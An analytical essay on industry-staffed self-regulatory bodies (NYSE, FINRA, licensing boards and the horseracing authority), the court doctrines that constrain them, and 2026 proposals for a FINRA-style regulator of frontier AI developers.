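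A regulator whose pay depends on the firms he regulates has a reason to go easy on them. The size of Grasso's pay does not prove that he did. But in 2005 the SEC censured the exchange for failing, from 1999 to 2003, to stop firms on its trading floor from trading for themselves at their customers' expense. The SEC put the harm to customers at more than $150 million. Grasso ran the exchange during those years, but poor surveillance could explain the failure without any favouritism. New York's attorney general sued to recover part of Grasso's pay, and the state's courts dismissed the case in 2008.

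The exchange replaced its board in late 2003. The SEC's 2004 release describes a board of 6 to 12 independent directors, plus the chairman and the chief executive. Independent directors had to have essentially no relationship with the exchange, its member firms or its listed companies. A new chief regulatory officer reported to a committee of independent directors that oversaw the regulatory budget, and another independent committee set staff pay. The industry had a 22-member advisory board, and the directors had to hold some meetings without it.

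These changes gave the exchange a more independent board than NASD had after 1996, but they left the regulators inside the business. In 2006 the exchange became part of a company with public shareholders, who had a reason to want less spending on regulation. In 2007 the exchange transferred its regulation of member firms to NASD, which changed its name to FINRA. The result resembles what the SEC's release called a hybrid model, in which each exchange remains responsible for trading on its own market while a separate body regulates the brokerages.

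### FINRA's seats and money

FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors. According to FINRA, the board now has 23 seats:

| Seat | Number | How it is filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | Comes with the job |
| Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect one |
| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms elect them |
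| Floor traders, insurance affiliates and fund companies | 3 | The board appoints one from each |
| Public | 12 | The board appoints them |

Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage or a self-regulatory organisation. A nominating committee recommends candidates for the public seats, and the board, including its industry governors, makes the appointments. Governors serve three-year terms and generally no more than two in a row.

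The board now has 12 public governors, down from 13. If decisions require a majority of those present, the industry governors and the chief executive could outvote the remaining public governors if two public governors were absent. When there were 13, three would have had to be absent.

FINRA had 156 large member firms and 2,847 small ones, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). Since each group elects three governors, a large firm's vote carries about 18 times as much weight as a small firm's. A candidate can get on the ballot without the nominating committee's support by collecting petitions from 3 percent of the firms in the relevant group, which meant 5 large firms or 86 small ones. In 2026 the committee nominated nobody for the open small-firm seat and left it to petitioners.

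FINRA receives no tax money and charges member firms fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. The trading fee does not depend on which market a firm uses, so FINRA has less to gain than an exchange does from attracting business to one market. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so they can't threaten to take their fees to a more lenient competitor. But they can still elect governors who want to keep fees and enforcement low. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and says it does not consider them when setting staff pay, which should reduce the incentive to raise money by punishing firms.

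Industry figures have had prominent roles in the changes since 2025. Scott Curtis, the board's chair since 2025, is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage group. In April 2026 the nominating committee nominated him for another term. The board appointed four governors in 2026, including Rostin Behnam, a former head of the US futures regulator, and Dan Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner who later became chief legal officer of the brokerage Robinhood.

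At its first meeting of 2026, the board approved five rule proposals under its FINRA Forward programme, including shorter waiting periods for exams and electronic delivery of regulatory requests. Curtis said the changes would reduce "unnecessary burdens on member firms", according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* (2026). The proposals look fairly modest, and cutting paperwork is not evidence of capture, but Curtis works for a company that bears those burdens.

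### How well FINRA polices its members

Critics can point to brokers who keep working after serious misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many of them found work at another firm within a year. FINRA can bar people from the industry, so these figures suggest that it could use that power more often, but they don't show that industry governors are the reason it doesn't. Some firms were much more willing than others to hire offenders, and a government agency with the same budget might have missed the same people.

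FINRA's defenders can answer that the study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which investors can also use to check a broker before hiring one. FINRA has also acted against large firms, and in 2021 it ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty in FINRA's history, for misleading customers and other failures. A large penalty shows that FINRA is willing to punish a prominent member, but not how much misconduct it misses. The trend in fines is also hard to interpret, because a fall could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement.

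Critics also argue that the Constitution does not allow a private body to hold this much power, and some brokerages have made that argument in court.

Researchers could use term limits to test whether a seat on FINRA's board leads to lenient treatment, as they could for Reserve Bank directors. Because the board's seven elected seats turn over slowly, the study would need many years of data, including FINRA's unpublished inspection records.

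## Supervision by agencies and courts

Brokerage executives sit on FINRA's board, but the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. This kind of supervision lets a legislature keep industry members and their knowledge on a board while someone without a stake checks their decisions. US courts have determined how much checking the law requires under the constitutional right to due process, antitrust law, and limits on the government power that Congress may give a private body. A board that meets one of these requirements can still fail another.

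### Judging a competitor

The US Constitution bars governments from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which includes an impartial decision-maker. A professional licence counts as property, so an optometrist who might lose hers can object if the people hearing her case would gain from her losing it.

In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alabama optometry board that had taken sides well before its hearings. Every board member belonged to the Alabama Optometric Association, which admitted only self-employed optometrists. In 1965 the association filed charges with the board against optometrists who worked for a company called Lee Optical, arguing that recent changes to state law had made such jobs unlawful. Two days later the board sued Lee Optical and 13 of its optometrists on similar grounds. In 1971, after winning an injunction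 against the company, the board scheduled hearings on the original charges.

A federal court stopped the Alabama optometry board's hearings. It asked only whether there was "a possible temptation to an average man sitting as a judge", a test that does not require a court to determine whether any member was actually biased. The Supreme Court agreed that the members had too much to gain, since the company employees they wanted to bar made up half the optometrists in the state. But it sent the case back for reconsideration because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile ruled that optometrists could lawfully work for a corporation.

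Six years later, in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court let Texas fill its optometry board in a similar way. State law reserved at least four of the six seats for members of the Texas Optometric Association, whose code of ethics kept out "commercial" optometrists such as the owners of large chains. Rogers, who ran one of these chains and also sat on the board, argued that the rival faction's majority would treat him unfairly.

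All nine justices rejected Rogers's challenge to the board's membership. In the late 1960s commercial optometrists had won a majority on an earlier board and tried to repeal its rule on professional responsibility, so the legislature could reasonably prefer a majority that supported the rules it had to enforce. Rogers had no right to a sympathetic board, but he would have a right to an impartial hearing if the board brought charges against him. The Alabama optometrists were already facing such charges, while Rogers was objecting only to the board's membership.

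A federal court in Georgia applied this distinction to a single board in *Wall v. American Optometric*. In 1972 nine optometrists asked the court to block rules that would have disrupted their practice of moving between offices attached to shops. The court refused, because the Constitution does not require rule-makers to be free of bias or interest. But it stopped the disciplinary proceedings that the board brought.

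Oversight that covers only disciplinary cases leaves a large gap, since a rule can hurt a competitor just as badly. If a state moved the hearing to a neutral judge, the judge would still have to apply the rule that the accused person's competitors had written.

Courts also want evidence of a real stake before they presume bias. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a unanimous Supreme Court held that a medical board could both investigate a doctor and judge his case, because combining the two jobs does not in itself violate due process. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Court found no reason to presume bias in hearing officers whom private insurers had appointed to decide disputed claims under Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The insurers paid these claims with federal money, so they saved nothing by refusing them.

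Due process is also little help when a board is too lenient. If its members vote down a safety inspection that would cost their employers money, they have usually taken no one's licence or property, so no one can demand an impartial hearing.

### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Rogers also raised an antitrust claim, but too late for the Court to consider it. Antitrust law can apply to a board's rules as well as its hearings. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and dentists who privately agreed to drive out cheaper competitors would normally break it. But in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court held that the Act does not apply to a state acting as a sovereign. A board of practitioners that excludes competitors therefore has reason to argue that its actions are the state's own.

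The U.S. Supreme Court set the conditions for this immunity in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. No public official could remove an elected member. By 2003, non-dentists had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. A dentist led the board's investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer on the board took part.

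From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling teeth-whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling the whitening businesses. The businesses left the market. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

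State law did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed, or asked a court for an injunction. Instead it sent letters, which avoided review by either the commission or a court. The U.S. Supreme Court thought state officials might not have known what the board was doing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, brought a complaint in 2010 and won in the Supreme Court by 6 votes to 3. If active market participants make up a controlling number of a board's decision-makers, the board is immune only when it carries out a clearly stated state policy to displace competition and the state actively supervises it. The Court gave few fixed requirements for active supervision:

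- The supervisor reviews the substance of the decision, as well as the procedure.
- The supervisor can veto or change the decision.
- The supervisor actually makes a decision, since the mere possibility of review is not enough.
- The supervisor is not an active participant in the market.

Beyond these requirements, the adequacy of supervision depends on the circumstances. The state does not have to manage the board from day to day.

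The Court reasoned that professional standards can blend with self-interest in ways that members find hard to notice, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Because judges do not examine officials' motives afterward to decide whether an action qualifies for immunity, the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

Losing immunity does not by itself make a board's action illegal, so the FTC also had to show that the dental board had unreasonably restrained trade. The board argued that it was protecting public safety, but the FTC found considerable evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe.

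The requirement of an actual decision comes from an earlier case, *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992). Title insurers had jointly set prices and filed them with state regulators, and the prices took effect unless the regulator objected within a set time. Officials checked only the arithmetic in some filings and did not check others at all. In Wisconsin, a filing stayed in effect for seven years before the insurers supplied information the regulator had requested. The Court held that this was not active supervision. A regulator's silence could result from neglect, so it was not evidence that the state had approved the prices.

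### What counts as control

Justice Alito, dissenting in the dental case with Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought the board was plainly a state agency and that its membership was irrelevant. States had staffed dental boards with dentists since before the Sherman Act. He also pointed out that the programme the Court had protected in *Parker* openly served raisin growers and depended on their approval.

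Justice Alito's practical questions were harder to answer. He asked whether a "controlling number" had to be a majority or could be a minority able to block decisions. He also asked whether a dentist who stopped practising during a short term on the board was still an active participant, and whether an orthodontist who never whitened teeth counted as one. Finally, he asked why the courts should look only at members' jobs when an industry can capture a regulator in many other ways.

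In October 2015 the FTC's staff answered some of these questions in published guidance. Under the guidance, a minority can control a board if, for example, the law lets it veto decisions. A dentist who suspends her practice to serve still counts as a participant, as does one who offers a different dental service from the one in dispute. The guidance does not bind the courts, but treating a veto as control is sensible because blocking a newcomer is enough to protect a market. Alito was right that the test misses other forms of capture, but a legislature can apply it before anything goes wrong, by counting seats.

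Two years after the ruling, Allensworth published her count of licensing boards, 85 percent of which had practitioner majorities. This suggests that the ruling applies widely, but where a majority combines several trades, a court might first have to decide whether they belong to the same market.

### What the states changed

After the ruling, states could either change who sat on their boards or supervise the boards they had. Judging by Allensworth's figures, few states seem to have chosen to end practitioner majorities. The Court also said that states could pay for board members' legal defence, which protects the members but not the competitors they exclude.

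Many boards at least took legal advice. In February 2016 a lawyer was due to brief California's occupational therapists on the ruling, the FTC guidance and an opinion from the state's attorney general, according to the California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Agenda Item 20* (2016).

In 2015 Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send the attorney general any licensing action they planned to take outside formal rule-making. The order would have covered the North Carolina letters. Georgia gave its governor the power and duty to supervise licensing boards in 2016, and Mississippi created a commission of three elected officials in 2017 to review new licensing rules. In 2019 Texas created an office under its governor to review proposed rules that affect competition when market participants control the agency proposing them. These measures put the reviewer outside the profession, but a governor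 or attorney general may have little time to review a dispute about dental scans.

Georgia's dental board required a dentist to be in the building when staff scanned customers' teeth. This raised costs for SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners through shops and by post. The governor had certified that he supervised and approved the rule. The company sued the board members, and a federal judge let the antitrust claim proceed because the governor's signature alone did not prove that he had reviewed the rule's substance. In 2021 an appeals court held that the members could not appeal that early ruling. The case showed that a governor's certificate may not be enough to end a lawsuit, but it did not settle whether Georgia's supervision was adequate.

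Teladoc's suit against the Texas medical board also depended on whether the state supervised the board. In December 2015 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, finding that occasional review by the courts and the legislature did not amount to active supervision of the board's rule on remote consultations. Texas dropped its appeal, and in 2017 the legislature ended the requirement that doctors and patients first meet in person. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for change, but the industry was also lobbying for the new law.

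Antitrust law has a limit similar to that of due process. It protects competition, so it can help a newcomer whom established firms shut out. But it may not help the public when those firms vote to spare everyone a costly inspection, because the vote may endanger people without excluding any competitor.

### Amtrak and the freight railways

Congress has given regulatory work to private bodies such as FINRA and the electricity standards body NERC. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may use government power only if it is subordinate to an agency that oversees it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

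The longest recent dispute concerned Amtrak, the US passenger railway, which runs most of its trains on tracks belonging to freight companies. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, a government agency, to write punctuality standards together. A freight company that delayed passenger trains could face an investigation and have to pay Amtrak damages. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could choose the standard, so Amtrak might get a standard the agency had opposed.

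The D.C. Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2013 because it considered Amtrak private. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, since the government created it, funds it and controls its board. The D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down again in 2016, this time because due process bars a self-interested body from regulating its competitors. That ruling went further than the Georgia optometry case, in which the court had allowed interested members to write rules.

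In 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck the arbitration provision from the law and upheld the rest, because without arbitration Amtrak could not impose a standard unless the agency agreed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, and the agency issued the standards in 2020. Under the 2018 ruling, a body with a stake in the rules may help write them for its competitors as long as a disinterested agency can reject them.

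### The horseracing authority

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety for American thoroughbred racing. Congress put it under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight in a 2020 law. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the racing industry, and nobody with a financial interest in the horses it regulates can be a director. Racehorse owners' associations and the state of Texas challenged the law.

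Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, recounts the case's history in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The original law required the FTC to approve any rule the private horseracing authority proposed, provided it was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2022 that this made the authority superior to the agency. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, using wording from the law that governs the SEC's relationship with FINRA.

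The court accepted that this amendment had solved the problem with rule-making. The owners objected that the authority still wrote the first draft, and that a bad rule could bind them until the FTC corrected it. Duncan answered that who proposed the rules had never been the problem, and that the FTC could postpone a new rule's effective date while it considered changes. The amendment therefore strengthened the FTC's review, but it will make a difference in practice only if the FTC uses its new power.

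Courts still disagree about whether the FTC has enough control over the authority's enforcement. The authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions without first asking the FTC. A person it penalises can get a completely new review by an administrative law judge and then by the FTC. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, whose territory includes Kentucky, held that this control was enough, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring its approval at earlier stages. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in 2024.

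In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider their rulings in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which had upheld a telecommunications subsidy fund with a private administrator because the government agency kept the power to decide. In December 2025 Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit again found the authority subordinate because it "lacks the final say" on rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. The plaintiffs' account, National HBPA's *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time*, quotes the court's conclusion that "back-end review by the FTC does not subordinate the Authority". In *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons expected the dispute to return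 to the Supreme Court.

The Fifth Circuit's objection has some merit, because a search or a damaging public charge causes harm before any appeal. But an agency would need many more staff to approve every subpoena, and if the Sixth Circuit is right about the FTC's powers, the FTC can already require approval for the most intrusive steps.

The Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers on nondelegation grounds, even though the authority had independent directors. The court rejected a separate claim that directors were regulating their own competitors, after the trial court found no evidence that they had a financial interest in doing so. Nondelegation concerns who makes the final decision, so even a board with no stake in racing would have failed the Fifth Circuit's test.

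The challengers also argued that the directors should count as federal officers, who must be appointed by the president, a department head or a court. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because it considers the authority a private entity. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that this reasoning would let Congress avoid constitutional limits by giving public power to a private corporation. The concern is reasonable, but if the directors counted as officers, the industry could no longer choose them.

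### Review before or after a penalty

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned whether a supervisor may wait until a penalty has taken effect to review it. In 2022, a FINRA panel ordered Alpine, a Utah brokerage, expelled for charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their money and securities. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of breaking an order to stop these practices and sought to expel it through a faster procedure. Expulsion under that procedure would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Without FINRA membership, Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC decided.

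In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The court found that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that expulsion before SEC review violated the nondelegation doctrine, but it let FINRA's proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's other powers are constitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

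Alpine's customers also had an interest in speed, because an abusive firm can do more damage while it waits for a review. In such cases, a supervisor could quickly approve a temporary restriction and leave expulsion until after a full review.

### What supervision needs in practice

A supervisor can review only what it knows about. North Carolina had a commission to review the dental board's rules, but the board's warning letters never reached it. A supervision law should therefore cover formal rules, informal warnings, enforcement policies and refusals to act. It should also let outsiders complain directly to the supervisor, since the firms that a board excludes have the best reason to report it.

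On 28 August 2026, the chief executive of the racing company Churchill Downs asked the FTC for an independent review of the horseracing authority, according to The Daily Record's *Churchill Downs asks for probe over bets at MD training center* (2026). He cited allegations that the owner of a Maryland training centre had improperly accessed confidential horse health records through the authority's online system, and asked about the delayed disclosure of a banned drug test. These are allegations, not findings, and the authority said it welcomed the FTC's oversight. To investigate them, the FTC would need the system's access logs and the drug-testing records, and the authority's rules would be of little use.

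Staffing determines how much of this information anyone can examine. Suppose a board sends its supervisor 300 decisions a year, and each takes three working days to review properly. Two reviewers who each work 220 days a year could finish 146 of them, fewer than half. The supervisor could fully review only the decisions that exclude competitors or affect safety and check a random sample of the rest, but it would need enough expertise to recognise which decisions need full review.

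Deadlines can make understaffing worse or expose it. If decisions take effect unless the supervisor objects, the other 154 in this example go through without a proper review, as many of the title insurers' prices did. If they need approval, they form a backlog instead. The horseracing law gives the FTC 60 days after publication to approve or reject a proposed rule, and the rule cannot take effect without approval. This combination is sensible for ordinary rules, but an emergency rule may need to take effect temporarily during the review.

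A supervisor that can veto a rule but not amend it may have to choose between a weak rule and no rule. With the power to amend, it can keep the useful parts and change the rest, but this requires technical knowledge. The FTC mostly handles competition and consumer protection, so it would need its own veterinary advice to rewrite a medication rule with confidence. If it relied on the authority's experts instead, it would tend to reach the same conclusions as the authority.

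If a supervisor can add requirements as well as remove them, its power to amend rules also helps correct leniency, which due process and antitrust law mostly don't address. The FTC and the SEC can add to the rules of the private bodies they oversee. But they have to notice that a rule is missing, and a board whose members benefit from its absence has little reason to tell them.

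## Proposals for an AI regulator with industry members

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. A body with industry involvement, supervised by a federal agency, would vet the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. There are only a handful of these developers, and they would help write the rules for when they and their rivals can release a product.

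### The plan of July 2026

On 17 July, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources in reporting a plan for a Finra-like body to vet top AI models. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's copy of the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The body would report to the SEC and give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards, but the report did not specify how many seats or votes they would have. It was also unclear who would fund the body, what it would test and how closely the SEC would supervise it.

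Giving Wall Street a say in an AI regulator might provide some balance to developers' influence, because banks want to minimise the risk that hackers will use AI against them, while developers bear the cost of tests and delays. Banks have less reason to insist on strict tests for other risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to want a regulator. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of its models because of US export controls, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing body would at least make the government's demands more predictable.

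Three days before Bloomberg's report, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to have industry funding and independent technical experts on its board. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his plan. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter of a "FINRA for frontier-AI".

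### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration was still considering the idea in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). By then, accounts differed on who would supervise the body. Bloomberg had named the SEC, but Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wrote that the body would report to a Treasury official. The plan may have changed over the summer, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

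President Trump then moved towards voluntary measures. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and two weeks later six companies signed a White House accord to police themselves. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission heads it with him (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force is supposed to consult AI companies, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

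The FINRA model is still an option. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how an agency supervises such a body. But Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has also said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, and that the task force's charter warns against overregulation.

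According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force also told AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December, its members met the signatories of the accord and set dates for carrying it out, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). None of these steps creates a regulator, and Bessent's plan was still a proposal.

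### Three designs

Several writers have tried to answer the questions the plan left open. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable if its designers get the details right, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute.

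*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal. Thomas had proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April, before Google or Bessent did. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, opposes a regulator that answers to the president. He would prefer that an independent board write standards for AI companies and auditors check compliance, as in accounting.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Thomas | Gadinis's accounting model |
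|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Some for allied governments and public interest groups | Two or three more independent members than industry members | Full-time members with no ties to a firm |
| Funding | No industry money for writing standards; companies pay for shared testing tools | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Salaries from a foundation that board members do not control |
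| Public oversight | Government advises on secret threats but does not write the tests | An agency approves every rule and can write its own if the body fails to act | Regulators can veto appointments but not standards |

### Board seats

Thomas would have the developers elect the industry members instead of giving each company a seat, so that no company could easily push through rules that favour it. This safeguard works better at FINRA, where thousands of firms vote. Thomas would initially limit membership to developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, an amount of computation that only a handful of models reach. If six developers elected five board members, nearly every developer could still have its own person on the board.

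The independent majority is therefore more important than the election, but Thomas's method of filling the independent seats could undermine it. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members, which Thomas wants so that the industry respects the people chosen. Suppose the board has 12 independent and 10 industry members, the same numbers as FINRA's public and industry governors. Five industry members could block any candidate, because a majority of ten is six. If three independent seats fell vacant and the industry members refused every replacement, they would outnumber the independents 10 to 9.

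Thomas would let the supervising agency veto candidates but does not give it the power to fill an empty seat. A statute could prevent long vacancies by keeping departing members in office until someone replaces them, or by letting the agency choose from the nominating committee's list after a few months.

Appeals create a second difficulty. Under Thomas's plan, a developer that staff accuse of breaking the rules could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Industry members of the board would judge a competitor, and might gain if its model stayed off the market. The Supreme Court disqualified Alabama's optometrists for a similar reason. If the ten industry members withdrew and the quorum stayed at a majority of all 22 seats, the 12 independents could decide an appeal only if all of them attended. A separate panel of independent members would avoid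 this problem.

Thomas sees some benefit in rivalry between developers, because they want the regulator to scrutinise their competitors. This rivalry may help with enforcement against one company, but not with rules that burden every developer.

Nguyen and colleagues rely less on the make-up of the board. They warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually change and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Their main proposal is to have public-interest institutions evaluate the models instead of the board, for example by combining the national security expertise of the research organisation RAND with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Even if the board became too friendly to developers, it would still receive test results it had not produced.

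The proposals would also reserve board seats for allied governments and public interest groups. These members might object to rules that suit American developers, but they would have interests of their own. France, for instance, is home to Mistral, which competes with those developers.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies lend engineers to help build the testing tools. These engineers could return to their employers knowing how the tests work, much as KPMG obtained inspection plans through people it hired from the PCAOB. To discourage this, Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that the job is not just a step towards working for a developer.

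### Who pays

Nguyen and colleagues worry most about industry funding when it supports the people who define what "safe" means. They compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. However, those companies could choose between agencies, so an agency that gave a low rating might lose the customer. Developers that had to use a single AI body could not take their fees elsewhere, so the comparison fits better if each developer hires its own evaluator.

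A developer could still put pressure on a single body by limiting its access to models. Developers now grant outside evaluators access one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose one agreement covering several years of funding and access, including access to models a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. A legal duty to provide access would be safer, because an agreement can expire and a company might refuse to sign the next one.

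It is less clear who would pay for the standards if no money could come from AI companies. Congress could, but its annual budgets are unreliable. Thomas wants to avoid them, partly because he estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year. He proposes a levy on suppliers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate.

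The levy would reduce a single developer's influence over the budget, but by less than it first appears, because some suppliers of computing power have interests in frontier models. Google trains its own, and Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. The legal minimum budget may protect the body more than the choice of who pays does, because it would stop these companies from lobbying the body itself for a smaller budget.

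Gadinis's accounting example shows another way to separate industry money from decisions. In 1973 accounting bodies founded an international standards committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the members of a new board began working full-time, gave up their positions at firms and started drawing salaries from a foundation. Large accounting firms kept contributing to that foundation, but trustees now separated the donors from the people writing the standards.

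### Public oversight and the president

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on dismissals from independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis concludes from the ruling that any federal AI regulator would now answer to the White House. Thomas agrees that no agency would be safe from political control, but thinks a private board could be, because under his plan only the board could remove its members.

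The nondelegation rulings limit how independent of the president a private board can be, because they require that an agency whose leaders he can dismiss have the final say. Thomas would require the agency to take public comment, give written reasons and face court review when it intervenes, and would limit its changes to subjects listed in the law. A president who wanted weak rules could still have the agency reject strong ones and defend its reasons in court.

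Gadinis's model has a similar problem. Regulators who could veto only appointments could not order a change to a bad standard. And if the standards bound companies in the United States, some public authority would have to adopt them, which would bring back the political control he wants to avoid. His model makes more sense if many countries adopt the same standards. More than 140 jurisdictions require the international accounting standards, so no single government controls them. For this to work with AI, several governments would have to want common standards even though their companies compete with each other.

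The Cato Institute warns that a supervising agency gradually takes over a private regulator. In its account, FINRA still does much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly sets the rules and reviews FINRA's decisions. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, since private regulators can punish firms and exclude them from a market.

Thomas has a good answer to deadlock. The agency could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline set in law, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. FERC cannot write NERC's standards itself. Companies that expected the agency to write a stricter rule would have more reason to agree on a rule themselves. The threat depends on the agency having enough expertise to write a good rule. Thomas doubts that the SEC could evaluate cyber or biological threats, and would build a supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and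 Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department that already tests frontier models.

OpenAI has proposed a similar role for the center. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* objects because virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium on AI standards run by the center's parent institute. Membership in the consortium does not give a company a vote on the center's decisions, but close cooperation could make officials reluctant to criticise their partners. The column also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who argues that existing law, including product liability, already covers the companies. Enforcing those laws would not require giving industry seats on a regulator, though lawsuits usually begin only after someone has been harmed.

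### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has separated independent experts from industry representatives. Article 68 of its AI Act creates a scientific panel to help the European Commission, the EU's executive, oversee general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects the members, who must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. In June 2025, it invited applications for a panel of up to 60 people serving two-year terms.

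Each expert must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone when doing the panel's work. The Commission's AI Office must set up procedures to manage conflicts that arise later. These procedures matter because many leading academics in the field work with companies. The Act does not specify whether, for example, a research grant from a developer makes a professor ineligible. The FDA studies tentatively suggest that a consulting role with one developer deserves more scrutiny than research money from several.

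Industry representatives sit on a separate advisory forum, whose members must be a balanced selection from companies, small businesses, civil society and universities. The forum can tell the Commission what a rule would cost or why a test would not work, but it has no vote on enforcement.

The scientific panel has limited power as well. If it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. Because the Commission makes the decisions, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would gain more from influencing it than from influencing the panel. The Commission is also open to pressure from national governments that want their own AI companies to succeed.

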